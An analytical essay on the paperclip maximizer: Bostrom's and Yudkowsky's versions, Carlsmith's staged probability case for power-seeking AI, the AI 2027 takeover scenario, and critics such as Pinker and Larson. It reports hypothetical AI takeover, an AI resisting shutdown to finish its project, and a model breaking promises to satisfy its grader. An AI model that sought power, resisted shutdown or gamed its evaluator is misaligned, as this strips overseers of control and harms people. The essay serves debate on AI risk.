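In Bostrom's version the programmers specify the wrong goal. In the same passage he says the makers might also build a superintelligence that serves only themselves, or one that creates a world that looks desirable today but turns out to lack something essential to human flourishing. His remedy was to give the machine a philanthropic goal from the start. He expected it to keep that goal, just as a friend who cares about you doesn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you. He thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

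Yudkowsky said in 2018 that he had instead meant an AI whose developers lose control of its utility function altogether. The resulting function looks random to humans, and it happens to assign the most utility per gram to tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. Nobody in this version asks for paperclips or anything like them. The LessWrong wiki renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* so that readers would not picture an AI that somebody had ordered to make paperclips.

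Researchers now call a badly specified goal a failure of outer alignment. A failure of inner alignment occurs when developers specify a good goal but the system ends up with a different one. Better instructions would fix Bostrom's machine, which has the first problem, but not Yudkowsky's, which has the second.

The two machines might look much alike from outside, since a paperclip maximizer that found the thousand-atom design would also fill space with tiny bent shapes, but their goals are linear for different reasons. Bostrom's programmers ask for as many clips as possible, and a sceptic can reply that nobody would ask that of a powerful machine. Yudkowsky's version avoids this reply but adds the assumption that the goal is linear. "Utility per gram" is a useful measure only if the second gram is worth about as much as the first. An AI whose strange goal levelled off after a few tonnes of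 squiggles would have little reason to cover a galaxy with them. Anyone who tells this version has to explain why training would produce an unlimited goal, and the evidence on training so far gives no particular reason to expect one.

Bostrom ends his paperclip passage by warning that we should be careful what we wish for because we might get it, and this is still the more familiar reading. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (5 December 2026), Walsh considers the disasters that might follow if somebody gives an advanced AI a poorly thought-out prompt. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. His wish didn't call for an unlimited amount of gold, though. It went wrong because it left something out, and a goal can do that without being linear.

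The LessWrong wiki lists other goals that illustrate the same point. An AI that wanted only to eliminate cancer could succeed at once by vaporizing everyone who might get it. One that wanted as many smiles as possible, as a stand-in for human happiness, might rearrange people's faces or cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. People usually tell such stories together, but the cancer goal is complete once no one is left who could get cancer. Only the smile goal gives the AI a reason to leave the Solar System, because it could keep making smiles for as long as there was matter to make them from.

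### A book, a game and the newspapers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the paperclip maximizer famous in 2014. Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) opens by suggesting that the end might come from "a superintelligence that just wants more paper clips". According to Chen, Bostrom devised the example to show how badly we picture such machines, since we imagine an especially clever maths nerd with a clever person's motives.

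The book also discusses whether limiting the goal would help. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells the limited version, in which the AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, but it can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it turns the Solar System into equipment for recounting them.

This version doesn't need a linear goal, but it does need an agent that places no value on saving effort. Suppose each count has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others. After ten counts, the chance that all of them were wrong is 1 in 10³⁰, so further counting could reduce the risk of error by at most that much. Like the machine with the red car, this AI would stop almost at once if it placed even a slight value on saving electricity.

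In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. It begins with a button that makes one paperclip per click. The player buys wire, adjusts prices and earns people's trust, partly by curing cancer and ending war, and later uses that trust to take over. The player sees instrumental convergence from the AI's point of view, because the cures are real but the player wants them only as a means to make more paperclips.

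After that the game moves into space. The player sends out self-copying probes, and some of them lose the original goal and become enemies the player must fight, which illustrates the problem of copies whose goals drift apart. To make the last few clips, the player has to take apart the AI's own computers. A complete game ends with no matter left and 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips, about three times as many one-gram clips as all the stars in the affectable universe could supply.

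MIRI's more recent writing relies on the example much less. None of the five key points in its introduction to the extinction threat, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, mentions paperclips or unlimited goals. Besides its claims about wrong goals, MIRI argues there that AI can surpass human ability, that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that sufficiently aggressive policy could avert the catastrophe. In the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published that autumn, and in its supplement, the typical AI has many odd wants instead of a single simple one. They argue that at least one of those wants will probably be insatiable, which would still lead the AI to claim the whole universe.

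Journalists still use the original paperclip example. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) retold it in September under the line that some AIs "might just want to make office equipment". Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* turns to it first when discussing how extinction is supposed to happen. The first sentence of ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press survey also from September, lists three ways AI could wipe out humanity: an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war, and the conversion of Earth into paperclip factories. In the survey's detailed discussion of weapons and germs, the danger comes mostly from people who use AI against their enemies.

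### What the example contributed

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has no reason to dislike people, unlike the frightening machines in earlier stories, which usually did. In an exchange that Econlib (2016) published, Yudkowsky explained to the economist Bryan Caplan that the maximizer doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive means forgoing some paperclips. Caplan found much of the argument too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The example was designed to establish this modest point, and anyone who accepts it can't assume they are safe just because a machine isn't angry.

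Unlike most other accounts of AI catastrophe, the story also has an ending that anyone can picture and that people remember, a planet covered in paperclip factories. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity. In a post that ABC News quotes, he complained that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

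The paperclip maximizer can also make the danger easy to dismiss. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to a childish style of thinking. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. In Nielsen's view, the fundamental danger is the power that such systems would give, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. Even an obedient AI with no goal of making paperclips would bring that danger.

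It is hard to say how many people the paperclip example has persuaded. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. These figures measure how worried researchers are, but they don't show whether that worry came from the paperclip example, the prospect of an engineered virus or the researchers' own work.

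### The case without paperclips

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), whose argument Thorstad summarizes, is the version that best shows what the machine's goal has to be like. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. He splits the case into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold.

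| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | What a linear goal would change |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build such systems | 65% | Nothing |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Nothing |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | A little, since such a goal always rewards power |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Makes long odds acceptable |
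| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | Leaves no point at which the system has enough |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Little |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. (Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.)

The first four steps don't require an unlimited goal, only a goal that power would help the system achieve and too little reason for it to hold back. A system whose goal is to finish one large project has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and it might do great damage in the process.

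A linear goal helps the argument most at the fifth step. A system with a limited goal might stop once it was safe, while a linear maximizer would have a use for whatever people still controlled. To take invented numbers, suppose the fifth step has an 80 per cent chance if the systems have linear goals and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. The total is then about 10 per cent with linear goals and 2.6 per cent without them. Someone could therefore think that trained systems will almost never have linear goals and still be left with a serious risk.

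Twenty per cent may even be too low, because humanity could lose power to many AI systems at once. Together they could leave people no room, even if no single system needed very much. A million AI agents, each fully satisfied with the output of one large nuclear power station (a billion watts), would use about 50 times as much power as people do now. A billion such agents would use roughly eight times the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

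The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, ends badly in a similar way. An AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it kills nearly all the remaining people with biological weapons because it decides they are in its way, not because it has a use for their atoms.

Linear goals do affect how people could respond to the danger. People could keep an AI with a saturating goal from rebelling by offering it a small share of the world's resources, but a linear maximizer would rebel even for a very small chance of getting the rest. The shape of an AI's goals therefore matters much more to whether deals with it are worth pursuing than to the basic case for worry.

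### Too foolish to be dangerous?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has attacked the paperclip maximizer since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. His best-known line, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, is that a system that pursued paperclips and was oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge.

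The charge of stupidity is hard to reconcile with Pinker's definition in the same passage, that intelligence must be measured relative to goals. By that standard, a machine that turns a planet into paperclips is very good at what it does. Bostrom wrote in a 2003 paper that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethical questions can be answered by reasoning. His machine might understand exactly why its makers would object and still have no wish to spare them.

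Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful version of the objection in 2021. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about the ends themselves. In their view, the case for danger assumes general intelligence to explain how AI could surpass us, but assumes merely instrumental intelligence to explain why the AI keeps its silly goal. But enough instrumental intelligence would make an AI dangerous on its own. An AI that could also reflect on its goal would still have to judge the result by some standard, and a paperclip maximizer's only standard is the number of paperclips. The objection is stronger against AI systems with many conflicting goals, because reflection could change how they settle the conflicts.

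Pinker's other point, that nobody would build and empower such a machine, is stronger. It seems right about a literal reading of Bostrom's version, but it doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's, in which the developers believe they have built something else. OpenAI didn't set out to make a model that broke 87 per cent of its promises when it believed its grader wanted the job finished. Developers could miss an unsafe goal in the same way, even if that goal weren't linear.

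Pinker also says that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a will to power, two traits that happen to go together in humans. In the instrumental convergence argument, power is only a means to some other goal, so the argument doesn't rely on that confusion.

The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but repeated his view that most predictions of AI doom are preposterous. His first example is the machine that turns people's bodies into paperclips.

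The arithmetic supports Pinker on raw materials. A human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for four paperclips, while Earth holds enough for 250 million billion per person. Under the marginal rule, the machine would still collect the iron in our bodies if it gained more than it used in doing so. But the argument doesn't depend on that iron, because a maximizer would care far more about delay, the heat from its industry and the chance that people might build a rival.

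Pinker also argues in his letter that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will go further. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would be able to do the simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 could do them, and an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. Alexander adds that the models that are best at one skill tend to be best at others, even without special training.

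Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange, which makes earlier doubts look dated. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes a report by AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible. But a very capable machine could have any goal, or hardly any goals at all, so progress in mathematics doesn't bring a paperclip maximizer any closer. Pinker is surely right that a superintelligence would have to run experiments, but this would hardly restrain a linear maximizer, which loses only one part in 5 billion of its reachable galaxies for each year it spends on them.

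Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the killing in *AI 2027* instead of the paperclip maximizer. That scenario is a better target for criticism because it is closer to what people like Alexander now defend. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

### Doubts about arguing from an example

Other critics object mainly to relying on a thought experiment. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson argues that thought experiments like this one reveal more about our intuitions and fears than about AI. He places the paperclip maximizer in a long tradition of such experiments. Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. The young Einstein wondered what he would see if he could run alongside a beam of light.

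Leibniz's mill depends on the visitor's feeling that no perception could be hiding among the parts, which a materialist need not share. Einstein's daydream led to a theory that physicists could test. The paperclip maximizer partly resembles each. Once someone fixes the utility function, the claim on distant matter follows by arithmetic, without relying on anyone's fears. Larson's complaint applies instead to the assumption that somebody will build a machine with that function. A vivid picture can make this seem likely without adding any evidence for it.

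Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* records a similar unease from inside the field. Garfinkel wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before effective altruists told people to drop other good work for AI. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) goes further, arguing that instrumental convergence has never been defined clearly enough to make real predictions and that, on the best reading, it has predicted AI behaviour poorly. Predictions of this kind, made before any evidence, also have a bad record in general. Arepo worries that people who rely on the idea may do less good than they could, or even encourage hostility between nations.

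A vague definition is a problem for claims about what most goals have in common. It matters much less for a linear maximizer, because the goal is explicit and anyone can check whether more steel would mean more paperclips. This may be why the example has lasted. The reasoning works best in this case, so the example is a poor guide to how well the reasoning works for other goals.

### Would a paperclip world be barren?

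In the short essay *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun, a computer scientist in Texas, questions the common assumption that a universe of paperclips would be worthless. Arun accepts that it would be a catastrophe for humanity but doubts that it would be dull. Making that many clips would take mining, interplanetary missions and vast amounts of science, and the machines might need something like play and art to stay inventive. If they ran different software, they could form partnerships and rivalries, and perhaps something that worked like love. Arun argues by analogy with evolution, which had only one "instruction", to multiply, and led to music and friendship.

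The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution had no planner to stop people from taking up pursuits like the violin. A maximizer could stop such pursuits, and would support science and play only while they led to more clips. Once it had found the best clip design and the best route to every galaxy, it would have a reason to melt down the laboratories to make more clips.

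Arun recognizes this and asks who would enforce the goal. Without a central authority, machines that devoted slightly more resources to copying themselves and slightly fewer to making paperclips would gradually take over, until making paperclips was only a leftover behavior. A central authority would make the civilization more like a single body, but rogue machines could survive like cancers or viruses wherever removing them took more resources than tolerating them.

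How quickly the goal would fade depends on the number of generations. Suppose one machine in a million is a rogue that multiplies 1 per cent faster than the rest. After the 73 doublings needed to put a probe at every star, rogues would still be only about two in a million. After 2,000 generations, they would outnumber the loyal machines by more than 400 to one. If each generation lasted fifty years, that would take 100,000 years, a very short time for a project meant to last billions of years. A maximizer that expected this would work hard to police its own machines, and the rich world Arun imagines would exist mainly where the policing failed.

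The value of such a world depends on whether the machines could feel. If a millionth of the energy behind Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives went to equally happy minds, it would support 10⁵² good lives, which would have enormous value on the total view. But a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to make its workers happy, and it would make them miserable if that made them work faster.
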